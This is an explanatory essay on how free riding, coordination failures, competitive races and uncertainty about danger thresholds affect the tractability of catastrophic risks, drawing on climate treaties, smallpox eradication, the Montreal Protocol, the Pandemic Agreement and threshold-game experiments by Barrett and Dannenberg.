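# How coordination failures and competitive races affect whether catastrophic risks can be reduced

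## Tractability, and why it depends on what others do

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm to a large part of humanity, up to and including extinction. Such risks differ in how likely they are, how bad they would be, and who has to act to reduce them. A single capable state could find an asteroid on course for Earth and push it aside. NASA, the American space agency, tested deflection in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos. According to the European Space Agency film *The Incredible Adventures of the Hera mission*, this made Dimorphos the first object in the Solar System whose orbit people had shifted. No other government had to change its behaviour for the test to work.

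Greenhouse gas emissions are a different sort of problem, because a single actor can do little about them alone, even a rich and fairly determined one. According to *GHG emissions of all world countries* (2026), from the European Commission's EDGAR database, the 27 states of the European Union emitted about 36 percent less in 2025 than in 1990, while the world's total rose from 32.1 to 54.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, excluding land use. The EU cut its annual emissions by 1.7 billion tonnes, and the rest of the world increased its emissions by 23.7 billion. If the EU had emitted nothing in 2025, world emissions would have been 5.8 percent lower, a reduction equal to a little over half of their growth since 2015. These totals can't establish how much European policy achieved, since emissions elsewhere might have grown even faster without it.

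Countries have the means to cut emissions by much more than they have promised. If every government kept its current pledge, emissions in 2035 would be 11 to 15 percent below the 2025 level, according to the UN Environment Programme's latest assessment, reported in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The most ambitious path still open for returning to 1.5°C of warming by 2100 would require a 45 percent cut. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion, according to the Programme's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Economists call this kind of situation a collective action problem, in which each actor's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than they could be.

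### The three-factor framework

People who want to know where an extra dollar or an extra year of work would do most good need some way to compare problems as unlike as these. The usual tool comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to answer such questions with evidence and arithmetic. It breaks the value of extra effort into three factors: importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that gives career advice, calls the first two scale and solvability. Written out, the framework is a product:

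good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The first fraction is importance, the second is tractability, and the third is neglectedness. The percentages cancel, leaving the same quantity on both sides.

Suppose that fully solving a problem would be worth $10 billion, that the world spends $50 million a year on it, and that spending 1 percent more would solve 0.1 percent of it. If the value is proportional to the share solved, that extra $500,000 would do $10 million of good, or $20 per dollar. If the budget were ten times as large and everything else stayed the same, each extra dollar would do $2 of good. This is why problems that few people work on rank higher in the framework.

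80,000 Hours defines tractability as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling the resources would solve. Its scoring table runs from 0.01 percent to 100 percent. This measure can be converted to the share solved per 1 percent of extra money if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling solves about the same share of the problem as the last. Solving 0.1 percent of the problem with each 1 percent of extra money then comes to roughly 7 percent per doubling.

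As *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out, the product of the three factors holds whatever the relation between money and progress, so by itself it gives little information about the prospects for future work. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, uses the factors as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness where a direct estimate would be too hard or too error-prone.

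In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) modeled progress on research problems, where nobody knows in advance how much work a solution will take. If z is the total spent so far, and an extra dollar raises the chance of success by k/z, then that dollar is worth kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner. B represents importance, 1/z neglectedness, and k tractability. Cotton-Barratt calculates tractability as k = p / ln(y/z), where p is the probability of success by the time total spending grows from z to y, assuming each doubling along the way is equally likely to bring the answer.

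Cotton-Barratt's example is nuclear fusion. When other people also fund the work, annual spending replaces z in the simplest version of the formula. He guesses that spending is $5 billion a year, that success would bring $1,000 billion a year of benefit, and that there is an even chance of success by the time the world has spent a hundred times what it has spent so far. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, and (1,000 / 5) × (0.5 / 4.6) gives about $22 of benefit per dollar. If success needed ten thousand times the spending instead, the logarithm would only double, and the benefit would fall to about $11 per dollar. He concludes that tractability may matter less than the other two factors, provided the problem is plausibly soluble and might turn out to be easy.

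The forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* starts from a baseline of a 10 percent chance of solving a problem with one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, to reach the same 10 percent, and most solvable problems are easier than that. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be solved by the next doubling. The post makes exceptions for problems that have far from logarithmic returns, that may be impossible in theory, or that, like teleportation, nobody has any plan for solving.

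### What the middle factor leaves out

A problem can avoid all the technical exceptions on that list and still go unsolved because nobody adopts the solution. In the fusion example, the trillion dollars a year arrives only once somebody builds fusion plants. That is a fairly safe assumption, since a power company would build one as soon as it was cheaper than the alternative. But a device that removes carbon dioxide from a factory's exhaust costs the factory's owner money every day it runs, so owners may not install it. The research may be no harder than for fusion, and k may be the same, but the benefit is also multiplied by adoption, so if adoption is zero, the benefit is zero.

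In principle, the framework can account for what others do. 80,000 Hours asks what fraction of the problem extra effort would solve, and an accurate answer for the exhaust device would take account of how many owners install it. In practice, "percentage solved per percentage of extra resources" reads like a fixed property of the problem, and people assessing a promising technology will tend to count technical progress as progress on the problem. A commenter on the post about the 100x range illustrated the difference with a brilliant plan to reduce air pollution in China, which might run into foreign funding rules that kept anyone from spending the money.

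Other people's choices also matter because they affect how neglected a problem is. Cotton-Barratt assumes, for simplicity, that what others spend in future won't depend on what you spend now, but acknowledges that this could be wrong in either direction. Early work can draw others in by showing that a field is worthwhile, or it can make them feel less need to contribute. 80,000 Hours adds that neglect is a good sign only where others neglect the problem for bad reasons. If they neglect it because waiting benefits them, a newcomer's dollar may only replace one that somebody else was about to give.

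*ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to back-of-the-envelope estimates of this kind, suggests correcting for this by counting only the part of the problem that seems solvable by a chosen approach and reducing importance to match. A European government acting alone would then treat its own 5.8 percent of emissions as roughly the whole problem. That gives a sound estimate of what it can do by itself, but leaves out the remaining 94 percent, which a successful agreement would make tractable. So a problem can have high tractability for everyone acting together and low tractability for each actor alone, and the difference measures how much there is to gain from changing what others do. Including adoption by others in the estimate first requires some account of why they hold back.

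### Two games with the same bad outcome

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides the standard account of coordination failures. Its central idea is the equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own choice, even if the outcome is bad for everyone.

Suppose two countries, A and B, face a common danger. A country that acts against it gives up 3 units, and its action brings a benefit of 2 units to each country. Each cell of the table lists A's result first.

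| | B acts | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A acts | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A does nothing | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If country B acts, country A gets 1 by acting and 2 by doing nothing. If B does nothing, A gets −1 by acting and 0 by doing nothing. A does better by doing nothing either way, and so does B, so neither acts and both get 0 when they could each have had 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A country that does nothing and gets 2 because the other acts is free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. With more countries, the loss from inaction grows but the incentive to free ride remains. If each action still gives every country 2 and takes 3 from the country that acts, ten countries would get 17 each if all acted, but any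 one of them could get 18 by doing nothing.

Now suppose that action works only if both countries take it. Eradicating an infectious disease is roughly like this, since a country that still has the disease can reinfect its neighbour. Acting still costs each country 3, and each gains 4 if both act.

| | B acts | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A acts | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| A does nothing | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

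If B acts, A gains 1 by acting too and nothing by free riding. If B stays idle, A loses 3 by acting alone. Both acting is therefore an equilibrium, and so is neither acting. This is a coordination game, in which each player benefits from cooperating if the others cooperate, so the players need trust rather than self-sacrifice. If A thinks B will act with probability p, A's expected payoff from acting is p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3, which is above zero only when p is more than three quarters.

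The two tables have the same payoffs when both countries act and when neither does. An observer who sees two idle governments therefore can't tell which game they are in, even though the games need different remedies. The prisoner's dilemma calls for changed incentives. A penalty of more than 1 unit for doing nothing would be enough, as would an invention that brought the cost of acting below 2. If the countries deal with each other for years, the threat of later retaliation can serve as the penalty. Assurance doesn't help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because a country convinced that its neighbour will act can get 2 units by doing nothing. In the coordination game, assurance is enough. Each country will act if it is more than three quarters confident that the other will, and an inspection or a visible first step could give it that confidence.

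Technical progress can therefore look like failure for years before it changes what countries do. If researchers cut the cost of acting from 3 to 2.5, neither country changes its behavior in the prisoner's dilemma. In the coordination game, the confidence each side needs drops from 75 percent to about 63 percent, which may or may not be enough for them to act. If the cost then falls to 1.9, both countries act even in the prisoner's dilemma, because acting is now in each one's own interest. Solar power may have passed a point like that in many places. The solar capacity that the world added between 2013 and 2025 was seven times what forecasters had expected in 2015, according to Xinhua's *联合国环境署：全球减排有成效但力度仍不足* (2026), a Chinese news agency's report on the UN assessment. The same assessment nevertheless raised its forecast of warming, mainly because past emissions data had been revised and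 because the United States had left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, and given up its pledge.

### Free riding, racing and lost shared information

The obstacle in the first table is free riding, which in its pure form is a failure to contribute. A free rider would welcome a solution provided by others, and the more they contribute, the better off it is.

A race, by contrast, is a contest that rewards arriving first and in which caution slows competitors down, as when two companies or two armies are developing the same dangerous technology. The competitors create the danger themselves by hurrying. One of them may be willing to invest in safety but not dare to, because it would lose its place, possibly to someone less careful. Funding safety work does not remove that fear. A rule that binds every competitor at once would remove it, because nobody would fall behind by being careful.

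The third obstacle, a lack of shared information, can stop actors from cooperating even when they want to and would gain by it. Shared information means facts that the actors know, and know that the others know, such as how near the danger is, what a rival has built, and whether a promise has been kept. If two willing countries in the coordination game are each 70 percent sure that the other will act, neither acts, because the game requires 75 percent. They need evidence of each other's intentions that both sides believe, and don't strictly need a fine or a cheaper technology. Without such evidence, the other two obstacles are also harder to remove, because a government can't penalise free riding it can't detect, and a competitor has little reason to obey a common rule if it suspects its rivals are secretly breaking it.

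## Why some shared dangers are easier to act on than others

Suppose three countries put 1, 4 and 7 units of effort into guarding against the same danger. If their efforts add up, as cuts in emissions do, they have 12 units of protection. If the danger is a disease that survives wherever defences are thinnest, they have 1. If it is an asteroid and only the best rocket matters, they have 7. An extra unit of effort on emissions helps equally in any country, but it helps against the disease only in the country with 1, and against the asteroid only in the country with 7.

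In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) called these rules summation, weakest link and best shot. Economists had usually assumed summation, under which free riding leaves too little of a shared benefit. Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall is much smaller under the weakest-link rule and larger under the best-shot rule. In a weakest-link problem, the smallest effort sets the benefit for everyone, so a country that does less than its neighbours gains nothing from their extra effort. Each country in a best-shot problem can hope that another will act, because only the largest effort counts. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had players choose their contributions one after another. The results followed the theory, with the least free riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot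 games.

### When one good effort is enough

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, is more optimistic about best-shot problems, which a single country can solve. *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly's (2009) review of Barrett's 2007 book of the same name, gives asteroid deflection and satellite navigation as Barrett's examples. A large country may gain more from either project than the project costs, which would give it reason to pay the full cost and let the rest of the world benefit.

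Whether any country acts on a shared danger depends a good deal on how many could. Say that deflecting an asteroid costs the country that does it 3 units and saves every country 5. A country that acts gains 2. A country that waits gains 5 if another country acts and 0 if none does, so waiting is as good as acting, on average, when there is a 40 percent chance that another country will act. If only one country has the rockets, it will act. If two countries have them, and they think alike and can't confer, each acts with a probability of 40 percent, and the chance that neither does is 36 percent. With ten such countries, each acts with a probability of only about 5.5 percent, and the chance that nobody acts rises to 57 percent.

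These figures exaggerate the danger, because real governments can talk to one another and an asteroid may give years of warning. But they suggest that a donor may be able to solve the problem by funding the most promising team, or by getting the capable countries to choose one of themselves to act and share the cost. Funding a weaker team is useful mainly as insurance in case the most promising one fails. The same applies to inventing a vaccine, but not necessarily to manufacturing the doses and deciding who gets them.

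### Smallpox and the weakest link

A country eliminates a disease when it stops the disease spreading at home. Eradication requires every country to do so, which makes it a weakest-link problem. Barrett's *Eradication versus control* uses game theory to examine when countries will achieve it. Sometimes eradication costs the world more than it is worth, and sometimes elimination is so valuable that each country does it unprompted. Between those extremes, the outcome depends largely on whether the last country that still has the disease would gain by eliminating it. If it would gain, eradication is a coordination game, and countries need only be assured that the others will eliminate the disease too. If it would lose, eradication is a prisoner's dilemma, and somebody has to compel or pay that country to act. The World Health Organization (WHO) can recommend elimination and embarrass countries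 that fail to achieve it, but it has no power to punish them.

Assurance is harder to get in a large group. In the previous section's two-country coordination game, each country needed to be 75 percent sure that the other would act. With ten countries and the same payoffs, each must be 75 percent sure that all nine others will act. If the countries' choices are independent, this requires about 97 percent confidence in each of them.

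Smallpox should have been easy to act on. By 1967 rich countries had eliminated it, but it still killed 1.5 to 2 million people in poor ones. Barrett puts the international funding for the eradication programme at about $100 million over ten years, and the benefit to the world at $1.35 billion a year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, those benefits are worth $45 billion, or about 450 times the cost. The United States alone saved $150 million a year by no longer vaccinating, so it could have paid the whole international cost and got its money back fifty times over. India gained about as much, mostly from avoided infections, for an extra cost of about $17 million. Many poor countries, including India, had already tried to eliminate the disease and failed because they lacked technical and managerial skill.

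The WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but Barrett (2007) writes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that the campaign "very nearly failed". Rich countries were reluctant to pay. The United States gave the most, but the programme met its needs only after others, especially Sweden, filled the gap. Barrett's explanation, as summarised in Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, is that each rich country expected another to pay and no strong lobby pressed any of them. Eradication was a weakest-link problem, but funding it was a best-shot problem. Any one of several donors could have funded the programme, so each waited, much like the ten countries with rockets. According to *New approaches to measles eradication, with special reference to Africa*, the United States now saves as much as it contributed in total every 26 days.

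The money that did arrive achieved a lot because it went to the weakest links. Rich countries paid only about a third of the cost of eliminating smallpox from poor ones. According to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, D. A. Henderson, the American epidemiologist who led the campaign, maintained that most affected countries spent little more than they had already been spending on control. The campaign made use of health workers and clinics that had been achieving very little. Anyone judging how tractable smallpox was in 1966 from the results of past spending would probably have been far too pessimistic.

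Countries also have more reason to cooperate on eradicating a disease than on controlling it. When one country controls a disease, its neighbours import fewer cases and have less reason to vaccinate, so control invites free riding. Rich countries that have eliminated measles at home gain little by paying for its control elsewhere. Eradication would let them stop vaccinating, which gives them a selfish reason to help. But a single location can delay eradication. When the polio campaign expected to reach zero cases by about 2005, Barrett suggested that the hardest place might be the Nigerian state of Kano. Twenty years later, wild poliovirus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

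### Why treaties to limit emissions stay small or shallow

Cuts in greenhouse gases follow the summation rule, and here the prisoner's dilemma applies fully. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups do worse than small ones, because each member's share of the benefit from its own contribution shrinks as the group grows. A member with a very large stake may contribute anyway, and the small members tend to rely on its contribution.

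No country has to sign a treaty, even when one seems the obvious remedy. Barrett modelled the consequences in a 2016 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and a 2021 set of lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum, *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, describes the model. In the model, countries decide whether to join, then the members choose what is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

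In the previous section's example of ten countries, acting costs a country 3 units and brings every country 2. Two members are enough to make a treaty worthwhile, since each gets 4 units of benefit at a cost of 3. A third country would net 3 units by joining but gets 4 by staying out, so it stays out. Neither member leaves, because the other would then stop acting and both would get nothing. The treaty therefore stays at two members, who net 1 unit each, while the eight outsiders get 4 each. If all ten countries acted, each would net 17.

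In this model, most countries join a treaty only when they have little to gain from it. If each action brought every country only 0.35 units, nine countries would have to join before acting benefited them, and nine would join. But even full cooperation would gain each country only half a unit.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 ran into this kind of trouble. It set binding emissions limits for 38 wealthy countries and none for more than 150 others. Barrett, as cited in Anomaly's review, complained that this let most of the world free ride and gave the wealthy countries no assurance that their own cuts would solve the problem. The United States refused to ratify the protocol, the penalties for missing a target were minimal, and growth in emerging economies soon outpaced the cuts. A 2009 summit in Copenhagen failed to produce a successor.

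### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

Damage to the ozone layer also follows the summation rule, but countries stopped it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated it, every member of the United Nations later ratified it, and CFCs were gone from developed countries by 1995 and from the rest by 2010.

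Members of the Montreal Protocol could not trade CFCs, or products that used them, with non-members. Each new member shrank the market open to non-members, until staying out made little sense, as Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes. The ban also stopped producers from avoiding the limits by supplying members from countries outside the treaty.

The effect appears if the ten-country example includes a ban on trade between members and non-members, and a country loses half a unit for each trading partner it loses. Joining still means giving up 3 units to get 2 back, a loss of 1. If five countries have already joined, a sixth would have five trading partners inside the treaty instead of four outside it. That gains it half a unit, which isn't enough to offset the loss from joining. If six have joined, a seventh would have six partners instead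 of three, a gain of 1.5 units, so it joins. The remaining three then have even more reason to follow. Once every country is in, none loses any trade and each gets 17 units. But if losing a partner meant losing less than a ninth of a unit, the ban would be too weak, and the last country would stay out even with the other nine inside.

A trade ban therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which countries can still fail to cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a shared benefit can achieve nothing better than a coordination game. A country that imposed such a ban alone would cut itself off from trade with all the others. The Montreal Protocol's sanctions spared early members that risk by taking effect only after enough countries had signed. Rich countries also set up a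 fund to pay for compliance by poorer ones.

Anomaly objects that the treaty's design may deserve less credit. CFCs had cheap and effective substitutes, whereas clean energy in 2009 was still much more expensive than fossil fuel. In the example, a lower cost of joining and a harsher ban both reduce the number of members needed before the rest will join, so we can't tell from one success how much each contributed.

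### Barrett's thesis and the Paris Agreement

In Gorecki's interview, *Scott Barrett is Not Hopeful About Climate Change, But He is Determined*, Barrett concludes from smallpox and Montreal that countries are good at coordinating but very bad at voluntary sacrifice. He says climate negotiators have spent decades asking them for voluntary sacrifice. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own pledge, other countries review it, and a new round every five years is meant to be more ambitious. A country that breaks its pledge faces criticism but no penalty. Barrett adds in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* that, besides tempting countries to free ride, the lack of enforcement may lead even willing countries to hold back because they have no assurance that others will cut emissions too.

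Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested pledging and reviewing in the laboratory. Players had to contribute enough chips, as a group, to avert a catastrophe, and in some groups they could name and shame one another. According to Barrett's slide presentation *The Paris Agreement*, review raised the groups' targets and, indirectly, the players' pledges, but did not change their contributions. The result is only suggestive, because players in a laboratory have no voters or industries to answer to. It is consistent with the gap between the pledges under Paris and the cuts that 1.5°C would require.

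Barrett's alternative is a set of narrower treaties in which each country wants to do what the others are doing. The best existing example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, a family of greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs. In his slides, Barrett suggests shipping, aluminium, electric cars and power transmission as further candidates. The slides also include an estimate that Montreal has cut greenhouse gases four to five times as much as Kyoto tried to, since CFCs warm the planet as well as destroying ozone. Barrett accepts that a climate treaty could not simply copy Montreal. The economy depends far more on fossil fuels than it ever did on refrigerants, so a ban on trade with countries outside the treaty would be much more expensive.

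The threat of catastrophe can sometimes lead countries to cooperate, as a trade ban can. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*, another of Barrett's 2016 papers, examines when countries will prevent a disaster they are able to prevent. If everyone knows exactly where the threshold for catastrophe lies, and every country's restraint is needed to avoid crossing it, restraint becomes a coordination game, but uncertainty about the threshold brings the dilemma back.

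Maggi and Staiger (2022), in *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta*, also consider future generations. In their model, if all countries reach the brink together, the generation alive at that moment does whatever it takes to avoid collapse, and a treaty is needed at most to coordinate countries. But everyone from then on is much worse off than earlier generations. If some countries reach the brink before others, the more resilient countries have little reason to rescue them, and the most vulnerable may collapse even with a treaty in place. Without a treaty, small differences between countries' thresholds can be enough to cause such a collapse.

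### The case that early movers change the game

Many countries, cities and companies have taken costly action to cut emissions with no guarantee that others would follow. In a pure prisoner's dilemma, hardly any would have done so without a binding agreement. In *Catalytic cooperation* (2018), Thomas Hale, a political scientist at Oxford, takes this as evidence that scholars have misdiagnosed the problem. He argues that the standard model omits three features: cutting emissions often brings private benefits such as cleaner air, countries differ widely in what they gain and pay, and past action makes later action cheaper.

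Private benefits and falling costs can together lead one country after another to act. Suppose that acting costs 3 and brings every country a benefit of 2, as before, but that each country that acts lowers the cost by 0.2 for those that follow. A country with private benefits of 1.1 acts at once. The cost is now 2.8, so a country with private benefits of 0.9 follows, then one with 0.7, and so on. After six countries have acted, the cost is 1.8, and even a country with no private benefits joins in. But if the second-keenest country had private benefits of only 0.7, it would not act, and neither would any of the others after it. On this view, if the Paris Agreement works, it does so by getting the keen countries to act and giving the others regular occasions to reconsider.

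The history of solar power is hard to reconcile with a model in which one country's effort only leads others to do less. Germany and a few other countries subsidised solar power heavily when it was expensive. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants then fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2023. Countries that had paid nothing towards those early subsidies also got cheap panels. This resembles free riding, but they used the panels to generate clean power.

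The test gives less support to the idea that early movers are enough, since world emissions were still rising in 2025. Cheap solar panels compete with coal plants but don't by themselves lead anyone to close one, and there has been no comparable fall in price in cement or aviation. Hale grants that too few actors may follow. He and Barrett disagree less than they seem to, since Barrett also credits Montreal with spurring investment in substitutes. They differ on whether the treaty has to force the change in incentives or keen countries can bring it about by going first.

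The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger made a more radical criticism in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), arguing that climate politics is chiefly a conflict within countries, not between them, over who wins and who loses. Anomaly had similarly attributed American and Australian reluctance over Kyoto partly to energy companies that stood to lose business. Where domestic conflict is the main obstacle, a promise from China won't do much to change American policy, and compensating miners might do more than another round of talks.

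### What local commons have that states lack

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that people often manage shared resources well without a government forcing them to. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes fisheries, irrigation systems and mountain pastures that their users had looked after for generations. Where these arrangements lasted, it was clear who had a right to use the resource, users helped write the rules, monitors answered to the users, and penalties began small and grew for repeat offenders.

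Some of this carries over to states, which write their own treaties and can monitor much of what other states do. But nobody can shut a country out of the atmosphere the way a village can shut an outsider out of its pasture. A government can also withdraw from a treaty, as the United States did from Paris, whereas villagers who break the rules still have to live among their neighbours. Montreal's negotiators partly made up for being unable to exclude anyone from the ozone layer by shutting non-members out of the market for CFCs. Ostrom later argued for tackling climate change at many levels at once, from cities upward. Hale agrees with much of this but notes that her approach includes few ideas for dealing with those who refuse to take part.

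### The Pandemic Agreement

Preparing for a pandemic involves all three rules at once. Spotting an outbreak early depends on the country with the weakest surveillance, inventing a vaccine depends on the best laboratory, and slowing the spread depends on everyone's combined efforts. WHO member states adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but they postponed its annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. Under the annex, countries would share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and would get access to the vaccines, tests and drugs developed from them. The agreement can't take effect without the annex (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

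Timing is part of the difficulty. A country with an outbreak has to share its samples within days, but the vaccines arrive months later, when the countries that make them will want them for their own people. African governments therefore insist that access and benefits carry equal weight. They have proposed that countries or regions always hold the pathogen material and data. To gain access, a manufacturer would have to accept a data agreement with the country or region and sign a contract with the WHO to share the benefits. Some negotiators reply that companies may get the genetic sequences anyway, which would leave the countries that supply samples with less to bargain with. Pakistan's delegate answered that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back". A binding contract could give them some of that assurance, provided somebody could enforce it during a pandemic.

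Negotiators reported substantial progress on both access and benefits in November 2026 but had not reached agreement after nine rounds of talks since July 2025, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). They planned further rounds for January, February and March. The World Health Assembly is due to consider the annex in May 2027, two years after it adopted the Pandemic Agreement itself, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

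## How not knowing the danger point undoes cooperation

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had to invent a penalty for staying outside the treaty. Some dangers carry their own penalty, because beyond a threshold they turn into a catastrophe that hits everyone. If a country knows that its share of the work will decide whether the threshold is crossed, it loses more than it saves by skipping that share.

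In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues built a laboratory game around such a threshold. *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance* (Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reviews the variants that followed. In the original game, six players received €40 each. In each of ten rounds they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, without talking to one another. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever money they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90 percent chance of losing it. Players who all gave €2 a round would finish with €20, and players who all gave nothing would finish with €4 on average, yet only half the groups reached €120. When the risk of losing the money was 50 percent, one group in ten succeeded. At 10 percent none did, as expected, since players who gave nothing would then keep €36 on average.

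Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, attributes the failures at high risk mainly to the ban on talking, which left players in a coordination game with no way to coordinate. A later variant of the experiment in the review supports this. With a 50 percent risk, 70 percent of groups succeeded when players could announce non-binding pledges, compared with 50 percent when they couldn't. When half the players started out richer, pledges raised the success rate from 20 to 60 percent.

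### The threshold model, worked in poker chips

Barrett's model predicts that talking will be enough to secure cooperation only while everyone knows where the threshold is. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with a game in which ten players each have €11 to spend on poker chips, which stand for cuts in emissions. A player can buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten costly ones at €1 each. Every chip pays €0.05 to each of the ten players. Without a threshold, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because a cheap chip returns half its price to the buyer but five times its price to the group.

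Now suppose that every player loses €15 if the group buys fewer than 150 chips. An equal share is 15 chips, ten cheap and five costly, for €6. If the other nine players buy their shares, a player who buys nothing saves €6 but loses €15.75, so buying a share is in that player's own interest. If nobody else buys any, one player can't get the group to 150 alone, so the best choice is to buy none. Both outcomes are equilibria, but each player is €16.50 better off when everyone buys a share. The known threshold turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

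If the players know only that the threshold lies between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth 15/100 = €0.15 to each player. With the usual €0.05 added, a costly chip returns €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group. The group would do best to buy all 200 chips, but no player gains by buying a costly one. Cheap chips alone can take the group only to 100, where the loss is still certain, so each again returns only half its price to its buyer. The only equilibrium is for nobody to buy anything, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

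How much uncertainty can the players tolerate? If the possible thresholds span R chips, a chip within that range returns 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer. That covers the price of a costly chip only if

R ≤ 15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8

so the dividing line is a range of about 16 chips. More generally, it is the loss from catastrophe divided by the net cost to the buyer of one more costly unit of effort. A bigger loss or a cheaper remedy lets cooperation survive more uncertainty.

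Even knowing the threshold sustains cooperation only if the loss from catastrophe is large enough. In one of Barrett's examples, with 20 countries and costs that rise with effort, avoiding catastrophe is worthwhile for the group if the catastrophe would cost each country at least 50 units. But a country has reason to stick to its share only if it would lose at least about 421 units.

### What the players promised and what they did

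Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in 40 groups of ten. Each player first proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Neither was binding. The players saw everyone's proposals and pledges before buying their chips. Ten groups knew both the threshold and the loss. Ten knew the threshold but not the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. Ten knew the loss but not the threshold, which could be anything from 100 to 200 chips. The last ten knew neither. A computerised spinning wheel determined the uncertain values.

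The table gives averages per group, in chips. The pledges are the sum for all ten players.

| | Proposed | Pledged | Bought | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both known | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Loss uncertain | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold uncertain | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Players who didn't know the threshold proposed more and pledged slightly more than players who did, but they bought about half as many chips. Four of their 20 groups bought more than 100 chips but still faced at least an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, and all four lost when the wheel was spun. Two of the groups that knew the threshold failed, each because a single player bought far fewer chips than promised.

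Pledges seem to have meant different things depending on whether players knew the threshold. When they knew it, 98 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When they didn't, 82 percent fell short if the loss was certain and 75 percent if it wasn't. Questionnaire answers suggest that players who didn't know the threshold used their pledges to get others to contribute. Most players in every treatment said they didn't feel betrayed, so perhaps few had believed the pledges.

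Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, as the model predicts for players who care about the average loss. But even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than the €6 cost of an equal share, so the result doesn't cover cases where the danger might turn out to be trivial or where people dispute whether it exists.

The prediction that nobody would buy anything was wrong. About a third of the players facing an unknown threshold bought no chips, but slightly more bought exactly ten, the number of cheap chips available to each player. People often give something in a prisoner's dilemma, particularly when giving costs little. In this game their giving did not reduce the risk of catastrophe, because a group that buys 77 chips is no safer than one that buys none if the threshold is at least 100.

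### How narrow the range has to be

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested the 16-chip dividing line with 500 students, varying only the range of possible thresholds.

| Possible thresholds | Return to the buyer of a €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
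| 150 exactly | decides a €15 loss | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation breaks down when the range widens from 10 to 20 chips, as the model predicts. The groups in the second row did better than their four successes suggest, because the other six still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping catastrophe. Their results didn't differ statistically from those of groups that knew the threshold exactly. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that the two papers probably report the same groups. If so, the papers don't independently confirm each other.

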